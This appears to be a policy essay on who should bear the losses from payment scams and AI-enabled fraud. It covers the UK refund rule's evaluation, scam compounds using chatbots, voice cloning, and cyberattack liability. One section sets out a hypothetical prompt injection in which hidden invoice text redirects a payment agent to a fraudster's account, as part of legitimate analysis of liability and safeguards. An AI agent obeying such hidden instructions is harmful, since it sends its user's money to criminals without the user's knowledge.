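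Many large banks were already refunding victims under a voluntary code that began in May 2019 and covered about 90% of relevant payments by 2022. In 2023, its members refunded 68% of what their customers lost. Firms outside the code refunded 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. Under the code, the sending bank generally paid the whole refund.

The new rule therefore gave the average code member slightly less to gain from stopping its own customers' payments to scammers. As the sending bank, it had been paying £68 of every £100 lost, and it would now pay at most £50. But every firm, whether or not it was a code member, now owed up to £50 of every £100 when it held the scammer's account.

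### How far losses fell

The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate the rule's first year. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) uses monthly data that the regulator required from 23 firms, which together handle 95% of Faster Payments. It also uses 15 responses to a voluntary survey and 25 interviews, 11 of them with payment firms.

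The rule applied to the whole market at once, so no unaffected firms could serve as a control group. Frontier instead compared April to December 2023 with the 12 months from October 2024. It treated the months in between as a transition, because firms already knew the final rules and may have started preparing. It dated each scam by when the victim sent the money, and counted only scams reported within six months. Without that limit, the latest months would have looked better than they were, because some victims hadn't noticed the scam yet.

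Frontier Economics found that, after adjusting for the season, scam losses were £6.1 million a month lower in the later period than in the 2023 period, a fall of about 21%, or £73 million a year. Losses peak every summer, and the 2023 period had four summer months out of nine, against four out of 12 in the later period, so an unadjusted comparison would exaggerate the fall, putting it at £7.7 million a month. Moving the start of the transition by three months in either direction gives estimates of £5.5 million and £7.0 million a month.

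The number of scam payments fell less, from 39,600 a month to an average of 34,700. By June 2025 it had risen to 44,600, above its 2023 peak. The growth was mostly in low-value scams, such as goods that never arrive or fake jobs that require an upfront fee. Some firms also said that once they tightened checks on large payments, scammers told victims to send several smaller ones. Impersonation scams like the pensioner's fell in value.

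### What the firms changed

Twenty of the 23 firms reported doing more of their own monitoring of outgoing payments, and around 15 had changed the warnings they show customers. About 12 had increased staff contact with customers who seemed to be in the middle of a scam, which the industry calls "breaking the spell". Eight began holding suspicious payments while they investigated. For incoming payments, firms mainly tried to spot mule accounts by watching for unusual transfers and vetting new customers more closely. These counts are a rough guide because they rest on Frontier's reading of what firms wrote about themselves.

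One firm outside the code had expected refunds to cost it as much as £15 million to £20 million a year. After a review led by its chief executive, the firm added new machine-learning models, started holding flagged payments and improved its checks on incoming money. It called its financial exposure "the main driver behind the investment". Its losses were about 50% below the forecast, but the forecast was easy to beat because it was made before any of this work.

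A large code member gave a more informative account. It said the rule hadn't changed its existing plans for better checks on outgoing payments. But without the rule, it said, it wouldn't have been making major changes to catch mules at the same time as another big programme. So the rule changed its priorities on mules, the one area where its liability had risen.

Firms still find it hard to warn each other about fraudsters. A small firm told Frontier that when it blocks a fraudster, the same person reappears with an account at another firm. Attempts to make data sharing compulsory have stalled. Sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims.

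The regulator has also published fraud and refund figures for the 14 largest banking groups since October 2023, partly so that customers could avoid the worst banks. Firms used the figures to compare themselves with rivals, and a few smaller firms worried about their reputations. But hardly any named publication as a main reason for spending money, and Frontier found no clear sign that customers left the banks that did badly.

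### Did the rule cause the fall?

In its announcement of the findings, the Payment Systems Regulator attributes the whole £73 million to the policy, but Frontier concludes only that the policy was at least partly responsible. Frontier says it can't measure how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

Its main argument is that the firms with the worst records improved most. The five firms where scams made up the largest share of money received cut that share by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest shares cut theirs by at most 23%, and some made no progress. For outgoing payments, the worst five cut their shares by 43% to 88%, while the best five ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise. Firms with more fraud had more to lose under the rule, so we would expect this pattern if liability caused the improvement.

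We would also expect some of this from luck. Suppose a firm normally receives £200 of scam money in every £1 million, and in 2023 a gang happens to target it and doubles the rate. When the gang moves on, the rate halves without the firm having done anything. Similarly, firms that were lucky in 2023 will tend to get worse. This effect, regression to the mean, probably accounts for some of the gap between the best and worst firms. It is a poor explanation for the fall across the whole market, where good and bad luck should roughly cancel out. Consumers had also lost slightly more in 2022, so 2023 was not an exceptionally bad year to start from.

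Other changes are harder to rule out as explanations. Firms outside the code often had weaker controls and may have been strengthening them anyway. A service that checks whether an account's name matches the one the customer typed expanded to more firms in October 2023 and October 2024, although the largest banks had used it since 2020. On October 30, 2024, three weeks after the refund rule began, a new law gave banks longer to hold suspicious payments. The data can't separate the effect of this law, which made scams easier to stop, from the effect of the refund rule, which gave banks more reason to stop them.

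Frontier thinks its figure may be too low because it assumes that fraud would otherwise have stayed at its 2023 level. Losses might well have risen, since online payments were growing and scammers had better AI tools. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The interviews link particular controls to the new liability, which the 21% figure can't do.

### Why the banks' own figures went up

UK Finance reported that claims of the kind closest to Frontier's definition rose by 20% in 2025, from £384 million to £461 million. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier counts it when the victim sends the money. Frontier cites evidence that investment scams may take as long as 18 months, on average, to be reported. Someone who put their savings into a fake investment in early 2024, before the rule, might not find out until the middle of 2025, and the loss would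 then appear in UK Finance's total for 2025.

The delay explains part of the rise, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. When Frontier took investment scams out of UK Finance's figures, claims were still 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. Some of the remaining rise may have come from romance scams, which can also take a long time to come to light, and from small scams, which had become more common by the summer of 2025.

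Delayed reporting is a less convincing explanation for the 22% rise in APP losses in the first half of 2026, because by then most of the quickly reported scams must have taken place under the rule. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that refunds reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter since the rule began, though slow claims from the first year were still coming in. The fall Frontier measured may have been real but short-lived.

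### Working out the net benefit

Firms refunded 54% of losses before the rule and 65% after it, but their total refund bill hardly changed because losses fell. Their other costs rose by an estimated £44–56 million a year, mostly for detecting and preventing fraud, with the rest for handling claims, disputes and paperwork. Frontier scaled up this estimate from 17 firms' figures, and firms struggled to say what they would have spent without the rule.

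A refund moves a loss from the victim to the banks, so it doesn't make the country as a whole richer. Frontier's calculation therefore leaves out the higher refund rate and starts from the money that no longer went to scammers.

| £ million a year | If firms' costs are high | If firms' costs are low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in scam losses | +73 | +73 |
| Firms' extra costs | −56 | −44 |
| **Net benefit, first estimate** | **17** | **29** |
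| Scams not yet reported | +18 | +18 |
| Rise in international scams | −39 | −39 |
| **Net benefit, second estimate** | **−4** | **8** |

The £18 million figure is based on the assumption that slow-to-surface scams fell in the same proportion as the others. The £39 million figure is based on the assumption that the rule caused the entire increase in losses to international scams, from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Some displacement is likely, because international losses, which the rule doesn't cover, had been fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, and most of the people Frontier interviewed believed scammers had changed tactics to get around the new controls. But attributing the whole increase to the rule is a worst case. Even with the higher costs, the second estimate stays positive as long as the rule caused less than about 90% of the increase.

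The result is more sensitive to the first line of the table. If fraud would otherwise have stayed at its 2023 level, the rule must have caused between 60% and 77% of the £73 million fall to cover firms' costs, before any adjustment for unreported or international scams. If fraud would otherwise have grown, the total reduction was larger than £73 million, and the rule needs to have caused a smaller share of it to cover those costs.

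Scams that send money to crypto exchanges grew even more, from roughly £59 million to £153 million. Frontier doesn't subtract this increase. The increase began in the spring of 2023, well before the rule. Many of these payments are also already in the data that produced the 21% fall, so subtracting them would count them twice.

The table leaves out the inconvenience to honest customers whose payments are delayed and the distress of scam victims. Before the rule began, the regulator forecast that the inconvenience would amount to £6 million to £25 million a year. Subtracting that forecast from the first estimate would leave between −£8 million and £23 million. Frontier estimates that there were about 34,800 fewer scams a year, and 85% of victims in a survey it cites described long-term effects. In money alone, the rule roughly breaks even or does slightly better, so its overall value depends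 a good deal on how much weight one gives to sparing people the experience of being scammed.

### Should a bank pay when it isn't at fault?

Critics of such rules object to making a bank pay for a crime it didn't commit and may have had no reasonable way to stop. Singleton (2026) makes this objection in *Be Wary of Making Banks Liable Without Fault for Scams*, written for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, in response to a case about a customer tricked into giving a scammer access to his accounts. In an earlier post, *Recommendations for a Task Force on Payment Scams* (2026), Singleton warns against making scapegoats of banks and wants them to work with phone companies, social platforms and the police. *First they came for the bankers* (2025), published in the Australian law society journal QLS Proctor, complains that sympathy for victims leads people to send the bill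 to "the nearest set of deep pockets". It adds that everyone ends up paying, and that law firms could be next.

This has some force as a point about fairness. A bank with excellent controls pays the same share of a given scam as a careless one. The burden also falls unevenly across firms. One firm's annual refund bill fell by £14 million, while another's rose by £18 million. Any increase was under 0.5% of revenue for most firms, but it was 2.6% for one. Small, growing firms find such costs hardest to absorb.

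The case for making banks liable without fault depends less on who is to blame than on who can prevent scams. Gerard Brody, writing as head of the Australian group Consumer Action, argues that banks are better placed than individuals to identify scams, partly because people think less clearly when they panic. If careful banks were excused, someone would also have to decide what counts as careful. The old disputes over cash machines suggest that banks might then buy whatever security would look best in court. The British rule avoids this problem for banks by applying a test of fault only to customers.

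That test is meant to reduce moral hazard. *Tightening banks' liabilities will not stop scammers*, by the financial industry trade body Finance Finland, warns that customers who expect a refund will take less care and that crime will increase as a result. So far there is little sign of this in Britain. Firms rejected about 3% of claims for lack of care in the rule's first 18 months, and 2% in the first quarter of 2026. Claims in which firms confirmed that the customer had invented the scam made up 0.5% of the total by value.

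Rejected claims are a weak measure of customer carelessness, though. Firms told Frontier that the gross negligence test is hard to apply even when they think a customer has been reckless, and some suspect more false claims than they can prove. Low-value purchase scams could also have risen because shoppers took more chances, but a change in scammers' tactics could explain the rise too.

Most people had never heard of the rule, which is a better reason to doubt that it made them careless. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about it, and only half of scam victims tried to get their money back. People could still become more careless as the rule becomes better known, but the distress that victims report should limit this, since a refund doesn't make up for that distress.

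Customers also can't be sure of a refund. After the rule began, firms refunded between 21% and 94% of losses, partly because they recorded cases differently and their customers sent different amounts to crypto exchanges. Firms also judged claims differently. One rejected more than a quarter of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care, while others rejected none for that reason, and firms classed between 2% and 38% of claimants as vulnerable. The regulator's headline rate of 88% is higher than Frontier's 65% because it leaves out claims that firms judged ineligible. The regulator has promised to consult on more consistent treatment before the end of 2026.

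### If the pensioner lived in America

The United States has no equivalent rule. According to Open Banker, liability for electronic transfers there generally depends on Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. According to *Banks Say You Authorized It* (Thoelcke, 2026), federal rules protect people whose money a thief takes, but not people a scammer persuades to send it. An American pensioner who tapped "send" after hearing her grandson's cloned voice would probably bear the whole loss. If she had instead read out her password and the scammer had tapped "send", she might have a claim. Singleton's November post is about a dispute of this second kind.

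The distinction makes little sense as a way to prevent fraud. The bank sees much the same thing in both cases, a large payment to a new account, and could delay either. But it has a stronger financial reason to look for the kind of payment it may have to refund.

American victims can still try to show that their bank did something wrong. Jeffrey Maas, a 76-year-old customer of PNC Bank, lost $390,000 in a scam that began with a fake bill for antivirus software and involved gold coins. Place (2026), in *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?*, reports that PNC denies it was obliged to step in, and that a state judge has let the lawsuit go ahead. Maas could still lose, and suing makes little sense for someone who has lost only £8,000.

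Regulators can also act against firms with poor controls. *Statement for the Record* (Rust, 2026), a submission from the Consumer Federation of America, describes a federal lawsuit that blamed operational failures for an estimated $870 million in consumer losses. In January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Block, which owns the payment service Cash App, to pay up to $175 million, including a $55 million penalty. But part of the bureau's case was that Block had failed to investigate unauthorised transactions properly, so the order did not create a general right to a refund for people who had sent the money themselves.

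## Who can stop fraud that uses AI

A bank that refunds a scam victim gets involved at the end of the fraud, after the criminal has chosen a target and told them a story. Criminals mostly use AI before then. The National Crime Agency's *National Assessment Centre Fraud assessment 2025* (2026) finds that criminals who target people and businesses in Britain, many of whom operate from abroad, use generative AI to improve existing frauds, not to create new ones. They use it to write messages, fake videos, clone voices and invent identities to open bank and phone accounts. In February 2024, criminals used fake versions of a company's staff in an online meeting to persuade a finance worker to transfer £20 million.

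### What AI adds to a long con

The best evidence on criminals' daily use of AI comes from the scam compounds of Southeast Asia. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in such operations, most of them victims of human trafficking. The paper is about "romance-baiting", in which a scammer befriends someone by text over weeks or months and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. In one Myanmar operation with about 300 staff, 87% spent their time finding victims and chatting with them. Senior staff took over to ask for money.

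All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages to get a reply, or used it to polish their tone or translate into languages such as Arabic, Cantonese and Spanish. None of the insiders reported that AI ran a whole relationship by itself. The main obstacle to this was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model, a gap that shrinks whenever model prices fall.

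Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could do the chatting alone. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI system. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers installed it for the AI and four for the human. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI.

The experiment shows that even models from early 2025 can keep up a friendship by text for a week. It is weaker evidence that AI is better at this than a professional scammer. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training. They recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app, which some volunteers may simply have wanted more. The volunteers had also agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can ignore the first message.

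Cloned voices are convincing too, but the usual evidence may exaggerate the danger to the pensioner who lost £8,000. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners took a clone for the real speaker 80% of the time and recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. According to *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, which tested listeners on strangers' voices, a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the speaker well, as the pensioner knows her grandson. But volunteers in a laboratory may be harder to fool than she was, because they aren't frightened and don't think a relative has just crashed a car.

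### The 370% rise

In December 2026, *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, quoted a 370% rise in fraud reports that named AI as an enabler. The figure came from the first annual assessment by Report Fraud, the national reporting service. The City of London Police, who run the service, announced a rise of 395%, from 193 reports in 2024–25 to 956 in 2025–26. The two percentages don't match, but either way the starting number was tiny.

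Recording also changed during the year, when Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud, an older service whose failings had probably discouraged victims from reporting. The Record's *UK account-hack losses surge as new reporting system exposes hidden cases* cites a police warning that the change makes comparisons with the previous year harder. The warning was about hacked accounts, but the new service collects more detail, which could easily have raised the AI count too. Victims may also have become quicker to suspect AI. Some of the rise is probably real, since losses in these reports went from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, but how much of it is unclear.

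The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*.

| | England, Wales and Northern Ireland, 2025–26 | United States, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports that mention AI | 956 | 22,364 |
| Losses in those reports | £9.6 million | $893 million |
| Share of all reported losses | 0.3% | 4.3% |

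The American share is about 14 times the British one. Criminals are unlikely to use AI 14 times as much against Americans, so differences in how the two services collect reports probably explain more of the gap. Both services depend on victims noticing AI. A victim in Madrid whose "girlfriend" wrote through ChatGPT has no reason to mention it, and the interviews from the compounds suggest there are many such victims. Others may blame AI for fraud by a human impersonator.

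Many frauds that involve AI would have happened without it, so even a perfect count of them wouldn't show how much money AI had helped to steal. Zawya's *Financial frauds cost global economy over $442bln in 2025* reports that Interpol considers AI-enhanced fraud 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods, but this comparison has the same problem. If the most capable gangs adopted AI first, they would have made more money than their rivals even without it.

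### What an AI provider sees of a scam

Scam workers who use ChatGPT leave a record with its provider, but most of it looks innocent. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations, had experts check a sample for realism, and ran them through three filters that developers use to screen messages. They did the same with other frauds.

Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, flagged 97.6% of conversations in which a scammer posed as a tax official, because these contain threats and demands. It flagged 2% of the romance-baiting conversations, and OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8%, all for the wrong reasons. In one case, OpenAI's tool flagged a joke about "rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment. OpenAI's and Google's tools screen for abusive language, so they also missed the tax scams.

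These filters check one message at a time. A provider can also look at a whole account, and one used for affectionate conversations with 30 people under five different names should attract attention. Gressel and colleagues recommend software that tracks conversations over time to detect those that quickly become intimate and then turn to money. But in the compounds, a senior scammer asks for the money, perhaps without using AI, so the provider may see only the friendly messages that came before.

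OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on some of the accounts they have closed. In October 2025, OpenAI described scam operations that appeared to be based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals used it to carry them out. That is encouraging, but the estimate compares numbers of uses, and a single use can produce a message that a criminal sends to thousands of people. Closing an account also doesn't show that anyone was saved from losing money, since the scammer can open another account or switch to an open-weight model.

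### Consent checks for cloned voices

A voice-cloning company can check whether a speaker has agreed to be cloned more easily than whether a script is honest. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies took no basic steps to prevent cloning without permission. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked customers to tick a box saying they had permission, according to Dataconomy's *AI voice cloning tools have almost no security checks* (2025). Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got around the check. Descript required the speaker to record a specific consent statement, which was harder to fake.

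Descript's check would have hindered the scammer who cloned the grandson's voice, because a clip from a social platform wouldn't contain the words the check requires. But the scammer could have used another company's tool to generate those words in the grandson's voice. A check at one company protects few people while its competitors only require users to tick a box.

Companies may have improved their checks since then. In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED how many users they had banned for scams, how they kept those users from returning, and how many unauthorised clones they had caught before the customer could use them. The Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, on which she is the senior Democrat, published her letters. ElevenLabs responded in Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) that it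 uses automated and human reviews and blocks the cloning of celebrities and public figures, but its statement gave no numbers. In July, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked regulators to investigate Speechify for failing to take reasonable precautions against fraud.

Even if every company strengthened its checks, criminals could still use tools that no company controls. *Small models, big threats* estimated the computing power needed for several kinds of AI-enabled crime, including voice-cloning fraud, using small open models. Ten older chips, costing a few thousand dollars in total second-hand, could handle any of the campaigns it simulated. Limiting computing power wouldn't help, because ordinary business uses such as transcribing customers' calls needed more of it than the crimes did. Models this small may not yet be good enough for every campaign, though the paper predicts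 they soon will be.

Voice cloning therefore fails Kraakman's test that a gatekeeper must be able to prevent misconduct reliably. Consent checks are still worth having, because they take honest customers only a minute and some scammers won't bother to set up their own software. But there is no good evidence yet that consent checks, account bans or published reports have reduced fraud losses.

### A grandson's voice and a celebrity's face

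Social platforms matter more than the pensioner's case suggests. Her grandson posted a video willingly, so the platform had nothing to remove, but most British reports of AI-enabled fraud don't resemble her case. The largest group concerns investment fraud, and victims commonly describe AI-generated videos of a trusted public figure endorsing a scheme.

If such a video runs as an advert, the platform has the video, the advertiser's account and the payment. It can check whether the advertiser is authorised to sell investments before anyone sees the advert. The platform also earns money from the advert, so banks complain that technology companies profit from fraud (Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026)). ElevenLabs' block on public figures also helps here, but it doesn't protect a private person like the grandson.

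The bank is less able to stop investment fraud than the sudden call. The pensioner has had only a few minutes to believe the story, and a delay gives her time to ring her grandson. A victim of romance-baiting may have trusted the scammer for months, and may even have withdrawn some "profits", so a warning from the bank is less likely to persuade them. But the bank still sees the payment, whatever tool the scammer used.

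Phone companies matter more than one would think from the number of cases. According to UK Finance's figures for 2025, reproduced in Verafin's *Fraud remains a national security threat as criminals steal almost £1.3 billion*, scams that began by phone or text made up 17% of authorised push payment (APP) fraud cases but 28% of losses. Their average loss was more than three times that of scams that began online. The origin of another 24% of losses was unknown, so the comparison is approximate.

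Protecting only one of these channels can push criminals to the others. The National Crime Agency describes how criminals responded to filters on text messages by moving to services such as iMessage that the filters don't cover. Something similar may have happened in Australia. *Continued action critical to combat fraud*, from the country's consumer regulator, the ACCC, reports that complaints about text-message scams fell from 77,365 in 2024 to 29,058 in 2025, while losses to online scams rose by 21%. Those figures don't show that the same criminals moved, but they are a reason to give duties to more than one industry.

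### Singapore, Australia and the European Union

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, gives banks specific duties, such as imposing a 12-hour wait on risky transactions after a customer sets up a new security token. It also requires phone companies to filter texts that contain known malicious links. If the bank broke its duties, it pays the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company didn't, the phone company pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss.

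This avoids splitting a loss into shares too small to motivate anyone. But when both companies are careless, only the bank pays, so the phone company has less reason to take care if it expects the bank to be careless. The framework also covers only phishing, where the criminal makes the payment with stolen login details. Most of the frauds in this section fall outside it because victims make the payments themselves.

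The Australian parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It requires companies to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. The duties apply to an industry only once the government designates it, and the government chose banks, phone companies and digital platforms first. A victim has no automatic right to a refund, but can seek compensation from any company that failed in its duties. If several companies failed, they can share the cost, with no fixed order for who pays first.

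Under new EU payment rules that negotiators provisionally agreed on in November 2025, a bank has to refund a customer if the scammer posed as the bank, and it is also liable if it lacked the required fraud controls. The bank can then recover the money from an online platform that knew about fraudulent content and didn't remove it. The deal still needed formal adoption, after which companies would have a transition period.

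| Scheme | Who pays | Would the pensioner get her £8,000 back? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Sending and receiving banks, half each | Yes, minus up to £100 |
| Singapore | Bank, then phone company, then customer | No, because she sent the money herself |
| Australia | Any designated company that failed in its duties | Only if one of them did |
| EU | Bank, which may recover from a platform | Only if her bank's controls fell short, since the scammer posed as a relative |

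None of the four makes AI providers as such pay, though Australia's government could designate more industries later. Britain's strategy, published in March 2026, places more responsibility on phone companies and platforms, The Record reports, but only banks have to give refunds.

The EU's rule for platforms would suit AI providers better than liability for every scam. A voice-cloning company can't recognise each dishonest customer, but it can act when police or a bank report an account. If it ignored the report, it would pay for the losses that followed. Identifying the company would be difficult, though. The pensioner's call wasn't recorded, and even with a recording, the police would need a way to tell which tool had made the voice. Hassan asked the four companies about this, including whether they mark their audio so that others can trace it.

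### When the scammer deceives the customer's AI agent

Criminals can also defraud people by deceiving the AI those people use. According to RUSI, fraudsters set up copies of the shoe brand Russell & Bromley's website after Next bought the brand and took the site down. In June 2026 a scam-checking service found that ChatGPT was including some of the copies in its answers to shoppers. Those shoppers at least saw the site before paying, but an AI agent, which carries out tasks on its user's behalf, may complete the payment without the user seeing anything.

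In RUSI's hypothetical case, a very small business lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details. Putting instructions in material that an agent is only supposed to read is called prompt injection. The agent follows the instructions and sends the money to the fraudster without the owner having seen the invoice.

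British law has two ways to get the money back, but neither clearly fits. A bank must refund a payment the customer didn't authorise. However, the owner authorised the agent to pay invoices, and consent can cover future payments, so this payment may count as authorised. The owner could reply that the permission covered only suppliers, not a fraudster who hid text in an email. The second way is the refund rule for APP scams, which covers very small businesses. It may not apply because the fraudster deceived software, and the rule requires the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer".

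If the owner had read the invoice and believed it, the banks would have had to refund the payment. As with the American distinction between authorised and unauthorised payments, the banks see the same transaction whether the invoice deceived the owner or the agent. Refusing a refund only because an agent was involved would leave a business less protected for using a tool that banks and technology companies may be encouraging it to use.

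Deciding who should pay in the end is harder, because several parties could have prevented the loss with little effort. The owner could have let the agent pay only existing suppliers, using their saved bank details. The bank could have noticed a new payee, or a name that didn't match the account. But a £900 payment to a new account isn't unusual for a business, and the owner has no practical way to test how well an agent resists hidden instructions.

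The company that provides the agent is in a much better position to stop this fraud than a company whose model only wrote a scam script. Its agent had access to the invoice and the supplier's old and new bank details just before the payment. The company could protect every customer by making the agent stop and ask whenever bank details change. It is probably the least-cost avoider for this fraud.

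A sensible rule would therefore have the banks refund the business first, then let them recover the money from the agent's provider if the agent had changed a payee without checking. The provider should have to show what its agent did, since it may hold the only full record. Otherwise the owner would face the same problem as Dorothy Judd, who couldn't prove that Citibank's cash machine was wrong. An owner who switched off a clear safeguard, such as a confirmation step, should bear more of the loss, because a full refund would remove the reason to keep it on.

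This rule has gaps. If the owner built the agent from an open-weight model, there may be no provider to pay, and only the owner or whoever set up the agent could add a confirmation step. A provider could also use its contract to shift the loss back to customers, so the rule would have to forbid that when the customer is a small business. And a trick that works on one agent could work on thousands of identical ones in a day, leaving a small provider with more claims than it could pay.

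Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, warned in October about "rogue agents" and a "liability transfer" to customers who let AI agents into their accounts. Agents still do little of the public's shopping. The British retailer John Lewis puts their share of searches at 2.5%, up from 0.3% a year earlier, so regulators have some time to decide who is liable before many people lose money through agents.

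## Applying liability to AI-enabled cyberattacks

British banks can refund a scam victim within days because the payment record shows who lost money, how much, and which two firms handled it. Cyberattacks rarely leave such a clear record. The table compares the pensioner's payment with the attack on the small hospital, where a criminal used an AI-written exploit nine days after the software maker published a fix.

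| What made liability workable | The pensioner's £8,000 | The hospital's two weeks on paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A recorded loss | The exact sum is in her bank's records | Overtime, cancelled operations and copied records, with no agreed price |
| A known payer | The sending and receiving banks | The software maker, but perhaps not the AI provider |
| A capped sum | £85,000 per claim | No natural limit, since one flaw can affect thousands of organisations |
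| A firm that sees the transaction and can refuse it | Her bank, before the money leaves | Nobody sees the whole attack |

The hospital could add up its overtime and technician's hours, but patients bear some of the loss too. One may get sicker while waiting for a cancelled operation to be rescheduled. Another may discover in three years that somebody has opened a bank account in her name, and have no way to tell whether her details came from this theft or another.

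The parties would also dispute the cause. The maker introduced the flaw and an AI model helped to exploit it, but the hospital hadn't installed the fix and had left a route from its website to its patient records. The British refund rule avoids such arguments between banks by splitting the cost regardless of which one was careless. Banks can accept that when each pays £4,000, but a company would find it much harder to accept for a loss that could bankrupt it.

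Suppose the attack cost the hospital £2 million. The British cap would cover about 4% of that. Without a cap, a flaw that cost 1,000 organisations £2 million each would leave its maker owing £2 billion. A real attack, NotPetya, did more damage than that in 2017, about $10 billion by a White House estimate. It spread through a hijacked update to accounting software from a small Ukrainian company, and no liability rule could have recovered more than a small fraction of the damage from that company. Other shared software is made by volunteers who give it away, with no company behind it.

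In the hospital's case, nobody can prevent the harm as cheaply as the pensioner's bank, which can pause a single payment. The AI provider may see that a customer is writing an exploit but not where the customer will use it. The hospital's server receives the request that lets the attacker in, but that request looks much like any other visit to the appointments page.

### Who should pay for the hospital's losses?

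Without a special rule, most of the loss stays with the hospital. That gives it a reason to keep backups and separate its systems, but it had that reason before the attack and still employed only one technician. If it also had to compensate patients for the copied records, it might move the appointments page to a hosting company, or buy insurance from a firm that requires a second login check. But the compensation would come from the same budget as the technician's salary. Attackers who don't care which hospital they hit would move to those with weaker protection.

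A software maker that was liable for attacks on its products would search its code with the best available models before each release and make updates install automatically. One company's work would protect thousands of customers, which is a good argument for holding makers liable for at least part of the losses. But if a maker had to pay even when customers ignored its fixes, it would probably force updates on everyone, and a faulty update could stop a hospital's equipment.

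A time limit would give both sides a reason to act. The maker could pay for break-ins that happened before it released a fix or within, say, 30 days afterwards, and the hospital could pay for later ones. The chip-card rule was similar in that a shop bore the loss only if the bank had already issued a chip card. Organisations take a median of 43 days to patch flaws that attackers are exploiting, so 30 days would be demanding, and the smallest organisations would need help to meet the limit. Attackers would turn to old products whose makers have closed, to software maintained by volunteers, or to tricking employees into revealing their passwords.

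An AI provider that was liable would tighten its filters, check more users' identities and delay releasing models that write exploits well, which might have stopped this attacker before the attack reached the hospital. It would also refuse more requests from people who fix software, and it might keep fewer records, because a record of the attacker's requests would be the hospital's best evidence against the provider. Serious attackers would switch to an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3.

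A split modelled on the British rule would refund the hospital quickly, less a fixed excess, as the rule does for the pensioner. The software maker and the AI provider would pay half each, as the two banks do, because one supplied the victim and the other supplied the attacker. The hospital wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. But if the attacker used an open-weight model, or if nobody could identify the provider, the software maker would have to pay the other half too, or all AI providers would have to contribute to a fund. A provider's payments to a fund would hardly depend on its own safeguards, so it would have little reason to improve them.

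The excess would also need to be much larger than £100. A pensioner would try hard to avoid being scammed, but a hospital's finance director might decide that relying on a refund is cheaper than hiring a second technician. Refunding only hospitals that kept offline backups and used a second login check would reduce this moral hazard, but it would lead to a dispute over each claim. Attackers would look for tools and software outside the scheme, probably including products from abroad.

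### European law and the software maker

The European Union has put new duties on software makers, though it hasn't adopted anything like the British refund rule. Its Cyber Resilience Act, passed in 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. From September 11, 2026, the act requires makers to report flaws that attackers are using, with a first warning within 24 hours. Its main duties start on December 11, 2027, when makers must sell products without known exploitable flaws and, in most cases, provide security updates for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

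The fines go to governments, so the hospital would get nothing from them. But they make neglect expensive for the maker, and they avoid the need to price each victim's loss. The act exempts volunteers who publish software without trying to make money from it. Foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties and face no fines. This leniency is sensible, since fining PHP's volunteers would mainly drive them away, but it leaves the flaws in their code for somebody else to deal with. A company that builds a volunteer's code into a commercial product is responsible for checking that code.

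Victims' own claims depend on the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

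A hospital in the EU couldn't use the directive to recover its £2 million, because only individuals can claim. A patient injured by a delayed operation might have a claim against the software maker, and the maker couldn't escape liability merely because a criminal had exploited the flaw. It could argue that it had published a fix, since the directive's preamble gives an owner's failure to install an update as an example of something outside a maker's control. Patients whose records the attacker copied would have more trouble claiming, because the directive covers the destruction or corruption of personal data, and copying does neither. Non-commercial open-source software is exempt under the directive as well.

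### What the law asks of AI providers and banks

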